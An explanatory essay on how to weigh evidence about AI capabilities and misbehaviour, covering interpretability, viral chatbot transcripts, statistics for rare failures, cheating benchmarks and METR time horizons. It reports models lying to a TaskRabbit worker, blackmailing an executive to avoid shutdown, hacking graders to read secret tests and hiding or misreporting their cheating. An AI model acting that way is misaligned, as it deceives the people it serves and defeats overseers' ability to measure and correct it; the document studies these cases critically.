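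When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers swapped in the features for California, it answered Sacramento. In a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model started the second line, and it wrote the line to end with that word. Given a pregnant patient's symptoms, it represented the likely diagnosis internally and used it to choose which symptom to ask about next, which is much the same skill as working out why an experiment failed.

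These findings are evidence against a crude version of the next-word argument, since the model was working towards a word several places ahead. They don't suggest that the model is secretly scheming either, because it planned the rhyme for "grab it" in order to do what the user asked.

One result shows that a model's account of itself can be unreliable. The model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the answer and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Later, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted a concept directly into the internal activity of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best of them correctly identified the concept about 20% of the time. So models have some access to their own states, but far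 too little for a model's report that it lacks a dangerous ability to be strong evidence.

These methods still explain little of what models do. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Their method doesn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work, whereas an agent may process millions of words on one job. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained networks in which nearly all connections are zero. They could explain some simple behaviours almost completely, but the networks were small and took far more computing power to train than ordinary ones of the same ability.

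Certifying that a dangerous capability is absent would require much more than failing to find it among a model's features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) searched for the boroughs of London among 34 million features extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Since the method can miss boroughs that the model knows, its failure to find some piece of weapons knowledge is not very informative.

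Suppose a method finds a capability a quarter of the time when it is there, and never reports one that isn't. A positive finding would then be conclusive. A negative finding would occur 75% of the time if the capability is there and every time if it isn't, so someone who thought the capability was 50% likely should lower that estimate only to 43%. A negative finding from a better method would lower it further, but tracing also works one prompt at a time, so it misses any mechanism that is inactive on the prompts researchers chose.

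A dangerous capability may also have no distinct mechanism for an inspector to find. To help somebody rescue a failing virus culture, a model uses the same reading, arithmetic and biology that it uses to help a student with homework. An inspector could identify each of these abilities and still not know how well they work together over ten steps.

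## What an alarming conversation or demonstration shows

Researchers can't yet rule out a dangerous ability by inspecting a neural network, so most of the public's evidence about chatbots comes from what they write. A transcript in which a chatbot threatens somebody proves that the model can produce those words in at least one set of circumstances. What else it proves depends on details that screenshots usually leave out.

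### Five questions to ask

- Who prompted what? An ominous question tends to get an ominous answer. The system prompt matters as much as the user's questions, but it seldom appears in the screenshot.
- How many attempts did it take? If a model gives a certain alarming reply 2% of the time, somebody who regenerates the answer 50 times has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once.
- What is the comparison? The most useful one changes a single thing, such as removing a threat or replacing a sinister subject with a dull one, and leaves the rest alone.
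- Does a simpler explanation fit? The model may have followed an instruction, continued a familiar kind of story or made a mistake.
- Could the model have acted on its words? A threat to shut down a power station is less worrying from a chatbot that can only write than from an agent with a login to the station's computers.

The same questions apply to reassuring transcripts. A chatbot that refuses one clumsy request for a bomb recipe might still give one to a patient user with a good cover story.

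### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft let a limited group of users try a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, code-named Sydney, ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, talked to it for two hours and published the transcript. The chatbot wrote that it wanted to be alive and listed destructive things it might do, including hacking into computers and spreading propaganda. It then told Roose that it loved him and that he was unhappy in his marriage. It also told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its confidential instructions, that its rules were more important than not harming him.

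Roose prompted some of this behavior. He brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of the personality that people hide, and asked the chatbot to imagine what its own shadow self would do. It responded with the list of destructive acts. The declarations of love are harder to attribute to prompting, since Roose tried to change the subject and the chatbot kept returning to it. Other users posted hostile or clingy replies they had received at around the same time, so this was not a single freak result out of millions.

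Microsoft said that very long chats could confuse the model or provoke it into a tone the company had not intended, and it limited conversations to five turns. That fits how a language model works, because once a conversation has become a story about a lovesick machine, the most likely next line continues that story. Sydney could search the web and write replies, but it had no tools for breaking into anything. The transcripts are almost no evidence of catastrophic abilities, but they are good evidence that Microsoft had released a product whose behaviour it couldn't control over a long conversation, which matters for lonely or unstable users.

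### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

In March 2023 OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described an episode that people still cite as a case of a machine outwitting a human. Testers at the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, wanted to know whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, the model wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The testers had told the model to reason in writing, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

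*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes details that the retellings leave out. A researcher, not the model, suggested using TaskRabbit. The researcher also browsed the web for GPT-4, which couldn't do so itself. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone hinted to the model that a lie would be welcome.

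The model's own contribution was therefore the messages, including the lie, and the reasoning behind it. This one example is enough to show that GPT-4 could produce a well-timed lie that fooled a real person. But it doesn't show how often GPT-4 lied without encouragement, or support the idea that the model came up with the plan and carried it out alone. The same testers found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources on its own, a result that got far less attention.

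### What models write about themselves

In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published an interview in which LaMDA, a chatbot that Google had not yet released, wrote that being switched off would be like death. Lemoine had told it early on that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and he had edited several sessions into one. When Nitasha Tiku, a reporter at The Washington Post, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like a person, so it had given her the robot it thought she wanted. His explanation applies equally well to his own transcript, where LaMDA's answers could have been following his stated assumption that it was sentient.

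A model's statements about its plans are no more reliable, even when the plans sound virtuous. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess the model's ability. After a checking program had rejected seven designs, the model found a file of a colleague's designs. It wrote that it shouldn't look at them because using them would misrepresent its abilities, but its next command opened the file. Anyone who had read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was honest.

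Asking a model about its behaviour afterwards doesn't help much either. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports that it found cheating in all of its capability tests. CyberScoop reports that the models failed to acknowledge it, and that fewer than half said the rule-breaking was wrong when a user challenged them. A model's report about itself is useful evidence only if someone has checked such reports against what the model does.

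Many published safety scores depend on answers like these without that check. A questionnaire describes a situation and asks the model what it would do, often listing the options. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that is told its company will retire it tomorrow and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent actually in that position would be working through messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email about a new model version, and nobody would point out that it faced a moral choice or list its options.

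They argue that agents differ from questioned models in four ways that affect behaviour. An agent's input is longer and messier. It can combine small, individually harmless actions into something no questionnaire would offer as an option. It gets feedback and adapts over many steps, and the software around it adds memory and planning. In studies they cite, models that usually refuse a harmful request in a chat often carry it out as agents, without any trick to get round their training. In another study, standard safety training made a badly behaved model look good in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

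Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that this evidence is preliminary and that nobody knows how large the gap usually is. Questionnaires could still predict some behavior in AI, as personality tests do in people. But psychologists had to show that people who score as extraverted also behave that way, while the makers of AI questionnaires mostly assume that a model's answers match its behavior.

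### The blackmail scenario

Experimenters can avoid the problem with questionnaires by putting an agent in a situation and watching what it does. In June 2025, Lynch and colleagues published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment with Anthropic that tested 16 models as office assistants with access to a fictional company's email. The models could read in the emails that an executive was about to have the assistant shut down and that he was having an affair. Nobody asked for anything harmful, but models from all the leading developers threatened to expose the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate, at 96%, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

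This is far better evidence than the Sydney transcripts. The researchers counted their runs, tried many models, and gave the models the means to act inside the simulation. But they built the scene to produce the result. Summerfield and colleagues point out that, according to the study's supplementary material, the story ruled out other ways for the model to meet its goal and put it under strong pressure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model with only one route to its goal may be solving the puzzle it was set, with no interest in its own survival. Some of the models reasoned about what was good for the company. However, Lynch and colleagues warned that such an artificial setting might also make their figures too low.

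The 96% is the share of runs of one script in which the model chose blackmail. It supports the claim that a leading 2025 model would usually choose blackmail when cornered in this way. It can't be used to estimate the rate of blackmail in real offices, because nobody knows how often situations like the scripted one arise there.

Later models do much better on the same test. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in it. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found no harmful action in 48 runs of a small replication that covered the blackmail scenario and a companion scenario about corporate espionage. The models may have become better behaved in general, or developers may have trained away just this well-known failure. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Haiku 4.5 Achieves Perfect Alignment Evaluation Score*, Anthropic found that training on prompts very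 similar to the test cut the blackmail rate a good deal but did not carry over well to other situations. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios.

Anthropic has since looked for other failures in simulated workplaces and found agents that altered records, hid a change to some code and mislabelled a transcript. These failures are less dramatic than blackmail but much closer to agents' ordinary work. A clean score on the old blackmail scenario is encouraging about blackmail, but it is little evidence of whether a model will fail in these other ways.

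### The ape-language critique

Summerfield and colleagues think that research on AI scheming (the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want) is repeating a mistake that several teams made in the 1960s and 1970s while trying to teach apes to use language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Koko, a gorilla, learned more than a thousand. The researchers lived with their animals, wrote down the most impressive moments and kept little record of the rest.

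Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first believed that his chimpanzee, Nim, could learn language. He recorded every exchange between Nim and its trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without noticing. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and repeatedly asked for an orange. The evidence now fitted a more ordinary explanation, that Nim kept signing until it got what it wanted.

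The AI studies have similar weaknesses, according to the critique. Memorable examples, such as the TaskRabbit one, spread more widely than the counts behind them. Many studies compare models with perfect behaviour, when it would be more useful to compare them with how often the same thing would happen by accident. One study of cheating at chess, for example, counted an unexpected move as a hack, though it might just be a bad move. Summerfield and colleagues do accept that OpenAI's o3 cheated, as it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games. In a study of deliberate underperformance, the researchers had told the model to give wrong answers, so the result may show only that models follow instructions.

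A model told both to finish a task and to let itself be shut down will sometimes do one and sometimes the other, and this gets reported as AI resisting shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues' most useful suggestion is to test the same conflict in a harmless setting, where the model is told to recommend dessert A and then learns that dessert B is better. If it wavers just as often, the shutdown result is about contradictory instructions. The comparison would be easy to run and would settle many arguments.

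Defenders of the demonstrations reply that one real example is enough to refute "it can't happen". In one study, a simulated trader acted on an illegal tip and then hid this from its manager. The researchers said that this single example could show that the behaviour was possible, but not how likely it was. The statistics support the defenders. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers tests in which people try to provoke harmful output. If a test procedure raises a false alarm one time in a hundred, a failure that others can reproduce is about a hundred times more likely from a model that can produce the output than from one that can't. When the behaviour is rare, a run of tests that finds no failures is nearly as likely from either model.

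The reply is correct but incomplete, because the ape researchers also had an existence proof. Washoe did sign "water bird", but it was unclear whether the signs amounted to language. Likewise, the blackmail study proves that a model will send a blackmail email in some conditions, but "the model wanted to survive" is an interpretation that needs the control conditions Summerfield and colleagues ask for. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to company email mainly needs to know that a model can send such an email and roughly how often it happens.

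Summerfield and colleagues take the danger of scheming seriously. They give theoretical reasons to expect it, and they want better experiments because of their concern. Their critique dates from July 2025, a year before models in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face even though nobody had told them to play villains.

### How strong the evidence for loss of control is

Uuk and colleagues published a more systematic appraisal in October 2026. They picked eight properties an AI would need to escape human control, and 19 influential studies that tested for them. Three reviewers independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A study's evidence counted as speculative if any rating was "insufficient", weak if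 the ratings were mostly cautious, and strong if they were mostly good.

| Property | Studies for | Studies against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (pursuing goals and using tools alone) | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Learning the wrong goal in training | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
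| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself and surviving elsewhere | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Situational awareness (knowing and using facts about its own position) | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |

"Weakly plausible" means that the studies point towards the property but have serious faults. It is not a probability. The verdict on copying is "speculative" because two usable studies disagree, not because there is no evidence. None of the 19 studies got a good rating for whether its results hold outside the experiment.

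The eight verdicts are less independent than they look in the table, since the blackmail study alone counts towards agency, self-preservation and strategic deception. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, and still found no strong evidence for any property. This undermines the claim that experiments have established loss of control as a danger, but it doesn't refute the danger, because the one strong study counted only against situational awareness, and that verdict could change if the reviewers scored more generously. The verdict on situational awareness is also the most likely to be out of date, since the review covers models only up to mid-2025 and the agents in *CheatBench* sometimes wrote that they suspected a test of their honesty.

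Better evidence may be hard to get, because nobody can responsibly let a model try to copy itself across the real internet. Uuk and colleagues conclude that regulators should fund more realistic tests and incident reporting rather than wait for a standard of proof that safe experiments can't meet.

### Turning an anecdote into a rate

A rate needs a count of failures and a count of tries, and even a count of zero failures contains information. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each try, independently, and a tester sees n tries without a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

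> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This estimate comes from what statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur gives the exact number of trials needed for 1% as 299.

The 48 clean runs in *Narration-of-Thought* are consistent with a harmful-action rate as high as about 6%. But the study included only three runs for each of 16 combinations of model, scenario and prompting method. Three runs are too few for the approximation, but the exact formula shows that a model that chose the harmful action 63% of the time would still avoid it in all three runs one time in twenty. The replication is decent evidence that the group no longer behaves like Claude Opus 4, but very weak evidence about any one model in it.

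Kaur's calculations also show why passing every prompt in a test is weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass all of them 59% of the time, and one that fails once in 2,000 would do so 77% of the time, so a perfect score hardly helps to tell the two apart. A perfect score is strong evidence against higher failure rates, because a model that failed on 1% of prompts would pass all 520 only about once in 190 attempts. Kaur concludes that existing public tests are adequate for common harms but fall short by a factor of a thousand or more for rare catastrophic ones.

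At a billion conversations a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand bad conversations a day. A tester who tried 300 conversations would have a 0.03% chance of seeing even one. By the rule of three, a tester would need three million trials without a failure to show that the rate was below one in a million.

Scale also makes a viral transcript less informative. Even if a chatbot behaves well 999,999 times out of a million, a thousand bad conversations a day will surely lead at least one user to post a screenshot, so we should expect to see one. How much those conversations matter depends on what went wrong in them. A thousand insults a day would be a nuisance, but a thousand correct answers to people trying to make a nerve agent would be an emergency.

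These calculations apply to real use only if the trials resemble it. If the model responds the same way to 300 variations on one request, they are closer to one independent trial than to 300.

### What measured cheating rates can support

Several groups now count how often agents cheat, and the rates vary widely between models. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 sets of tests. One set gives agents 25 scenarios in which they could score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

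A single run of each scenario could only give multiples of 4%, so the 0.8% must come from repeated runs. Repeated runs show how a model behaves in those 25 scenarios, but not how it would behave in a different one. GPT-6.2 Astra could have scored 0.8% by cheating a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the others, and a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario may therefore account for the gap between first place and Anthropic's models.

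This objection doesn't undermine the big gap. If each scenario counts as one all-or-nothing observation, which is the most cautious assumption, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. That margin is too wide to rank Grok 4.7 against Gemini 3.8 Flash, but both are clearly far above 4%. Even a model that cheated in none of the 25 scenarios might, by the rule of three, still cheat in roughly one kind of situation out of nine.

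More runs narrow the margin of error. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI gave each model 475 runs of its hacking tests and found cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. With 475 independent runs, the margin of error for each rate is about three percentage points, so the two OpenAI models may well cheat equally often, while GPT-5.4 probably cheats more often than Opus 4.7.

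*CheatBench*, from the Center for AI Safety, covers ten kinds of work, and its results depend heavily on which kind is tested. Each task plants a clue to something the agent shouldn't use, such as a rival's finished work, and counts an attempt to use it. Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest overall rate, 11%, but it tried to cheat 62% of the time in mathematical research and never in five other categories. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to cheat in every knowledge-work task but in only 2% of board games, so it would have seemed honest to someone who tested only board games. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash again did very badly, at 78% and 75%, though their figures differ between the two sets of tests.

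The software an agent runs in and the wording of its instructions also affect how often it cheats. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta's own software to a general-purpose set-up, its average cheating rate rose from 42% to 97%. In a chess task, they replaced an instruction to beat the best chess programs with one to demonstrate its ability against other players, and cheating fell sharply. A plain reminder not to cheat often reduced cheating a good deal but did not reliably stop it. They warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

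It is also unclear how far a cheating rate predicts other misbehaviour. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, treats cheating on small tasks as a warning about large ones. An experiment at Anthropic only partly supports this. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, the kind that reward cheating. The model readily hacked and cheated, but it was no worse than the ordinary version on tasks that involved no hacking, benchmark or grading. It also refused to help with a terrorist plot, but complied when the researchers told it that they would grade the task and put a grader in plain view.

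## How to get from a test score to what the model can do

In tests of capability, unlike measures of propensity such as cheating rates, a success is much stronger evidence than a failure. In 2024, researchers at Meta tested GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, and it exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a program's allotted memory. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a debugger, a code browser and a way to run Python. It exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) use this case in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* to argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one.

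The 5% was a good measurement of GPT-4 Turbo in Meta's set-up, but it would have been a mistake to treat it as a fact about the model alone. A model that solves a task without cheating can do that task, but a failure only means that it didn't succeed with these instructions, these tools and this much time. Somebody with a better idea may still get it to succeed. Most scores are therefore lower bounds on what a model can do, though only for the kind of task tested. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, a model that answers 60% of a set of security questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set, but real attackers don't get their problems from a question set.

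### What moves a score

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The easiest method is to improve the prompt, for instance by asking the model to check its answer or try a different approach. Better tools and software around the model can matter far more. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, puts an agent in an unfamiliar game without instructions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% with the standard software, which deletes that reasoning after every move.

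Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that rival developers can't use the software behind the higher score. That is a fair objection when ranking models, which should all be tested under the same rules. But the 99.9% score is the one to use for judging what Astra can do, because someone with a serious purpose would not wipe the model's memory after each step.

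Refusals lower scores too. A model that declines to write an exploit gets the same zero as one that doesn't know how. Testers deal with this by using a helpful-only version, turning off the classifiers, and reading the model's written reasoning to see whether it was stuck or unwilling. (A model might also do badly on purpose, which is a separate problem.)

Further training is the most powerful method and the hardest to interpret, because it can either bring out an ability that the model already had or teach it a new one. The difference matters for risk. If the ability is already there, a person with little money may be able to unlock it with a few examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that the two cases can look identical before the training starts, and they propose a way to measure how much the training added:

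> EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the model's loss on each of n training examples when it first meets that example, and L_test(θ*) is the fully trained model's average loss on new examples. Suppose two models are each trained on 1,000 yes-or-no virology questions, with loss measured in bits, so that a blind guess has a loss of one bit. The first model guesses on the first 20 questions and then has a loss of only 0.1 bits per question. Its total loss is 20 + 98 = 118 bits, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 leaves 18. The second model guesses on the first 800 questions before it reaches the same level, so its figure is 800 + 20 − 100 = 720. Both models started at chance and finished equally good. But 18 bits is far too little information to teach a model virology, so the first model almost certainly had the knowledge already and only had to learn what the task was. The paper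 develops the measure on toy models, and safety testers don't yet report it routinely.

### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts make a rare success likely, just as they do a rare failure. A model that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50. A model with a low score can therefore still have an ability that anyone willing to keep trying could use.

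The attempts have to be independent, though. As with cheating rates, an average can hide big differences between tasks. If the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, it will still solve only 5% of them after 50 attempts at each, so testers need to report results task by task.

The person also has to recognise a success. Someone with 50 candidate recipes, two or three of which work, still has only about a 5% chance of picking a good one if they can't tell which ones work. Attackers in computing often can tell, because the exploit either gets them into the machine or doesn't. Somebody growing a virus may need weeks to check each attempt, so the 92% is out of reach for them.

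In June 2026, AISI measured how much recognizing a correct answer matters. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers to each problem. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, resubmitting raised the share of problems solved by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and by 9.3 without it. Even the 9.3-point gain overstates what the models can do, because a problem counted as solved if any of the answers was right. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of the tests. On medical questions, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

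### Computing time

The same study measured how much scores rise when a model can work for longer. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, had budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When a conversation grew too long, the software replaced the older parts with a summary so that the model could continue.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
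|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Testers already use large budgets for software tasks, which may partly explain the small gains there. But it can't be the full explanation, because HealthBench's budget grew more than 600-fold and its scores hardly moved. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra computing helps on tasks where the model can use it, for example to search, run code or check its work. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

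Extra computing does help with hacking. AISI added earlier results from 71 small hacking puzzles, where all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models benefited most from large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget will therefore understate the newest models' abilities more than those of older models, and make progress look slower than it is.

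The high end of such a curve gives an idea of what a government or a rich criminal group could get from the model, and the low end of what a teenager with a monthly subscription could get.

### When a score is too high

A correct answer shows ability only if the model worked it out. Test questions leak onto the internet and from there into training data, so the model may just be recalling the answer. If a fifth of the questions have leaked and the model gets all of those right, a model with a true ability of 50% scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an earlier audit which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test samples to ChatGPT in one year by using it in their studies. Fresh or private questions are the best protection. A much lower score on new questions than on old public ones of equal difficulty is a strong sign of a leak.

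Lenient grading is another problem, and it gets worse when a model makes repeated attempts. The grader is often another model. If the grader wrongly passes 1% of bad answers, a model that submits 50 bad answers has a nearly 40% chance of getting at least one through. Multiple-choice questions have a similar weakness, since a model that learns whether each answer was right can try the options one by one. McFadyen and colleagues left such questions out.

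Small differences between scores also deserve suspicion. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes an analysis of 60 widely used tests, 29 of which no longer did much to distinguish the best models from one another. It also cites a review of 445 articles on such tests, which found that only 16% of the articles used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

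Tests also differ from the real job because testers prefer tasks that are self-contained and easy to mark, and models are good at those. For example, a model's excellent answers to written biology questions don't show that someone who reads them could do the laboratory work.

### METR's time horizon

Since a percentage means little without knowing how hard the questions were, METR converts scores into time. It gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take a skilled human anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, and finds the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

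> P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6 succeeds 77% of the time on a 30-minute task, because two hours is 30 minutes doubled twice, which makes log₂ h − log₂ t equal to 2. On an eight-hour task the difference is −2, and the model succeeds 23% of the time. For 80% reliability, the task can't be longer than about 24 minutes. That is a fifth of the two-hour horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same drop in real models. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that you can leave the model alone for two hours. The figure measures how long the task takes a human, and not, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's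 Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, how long the model itself works.

Horizons have grown very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. But the last figure had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To place the 50% point on the curve, METR needs long tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them.

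The method did not give a reliable estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the secret tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Counting the cheating runs as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure. Discarding them left several of the most informative long tasks with no data and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

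The usual rule of counting cheating as failure gives a lower bound, since a model that cheated might also have managed the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with programming ability it never showed, although breaking into a test's grading system is itself a worrying skill. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend. That may well be right, but it is an expert judgement rather than a measurement. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR did not change its conclusions as a result.

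METR was still having trouble in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Other critics think the horizons are too long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in those companies' daily work than the charts suggest, because real work is messier. This is a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as "can replace a programmer for a day and a half". It is less reassuring about hacking, where the goal is often clear and the attacker knows when the attack has worked.

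### The length of hacking tasks

AISI applies METR's method to hacking, with a stricter standard of 80% success. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, which multiplies them by 2.8 a year. By February 2026 it estimated that they had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which multiplies them by 5.9 a year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had horizons well above even the faster trend, and AISI could not yet tell whether they were the start of a new one.

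Leaving out any single earlier model moves the 4.7-month doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, a separate group that worked with ten security professionals, got a similar 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The horizon itself is much less certain than its upward trend. Only six of AISI's tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

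AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to take over. On 1 December 2026 it published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, which took five months to build and has no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it was able to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

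The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so we can be 95% confident that its true success rate on this range is at least 78%. If a tester had stopped each run at 2.5 million tokens, about a thirtieth of what the median run used, they would almost certainly have recorded no successes.

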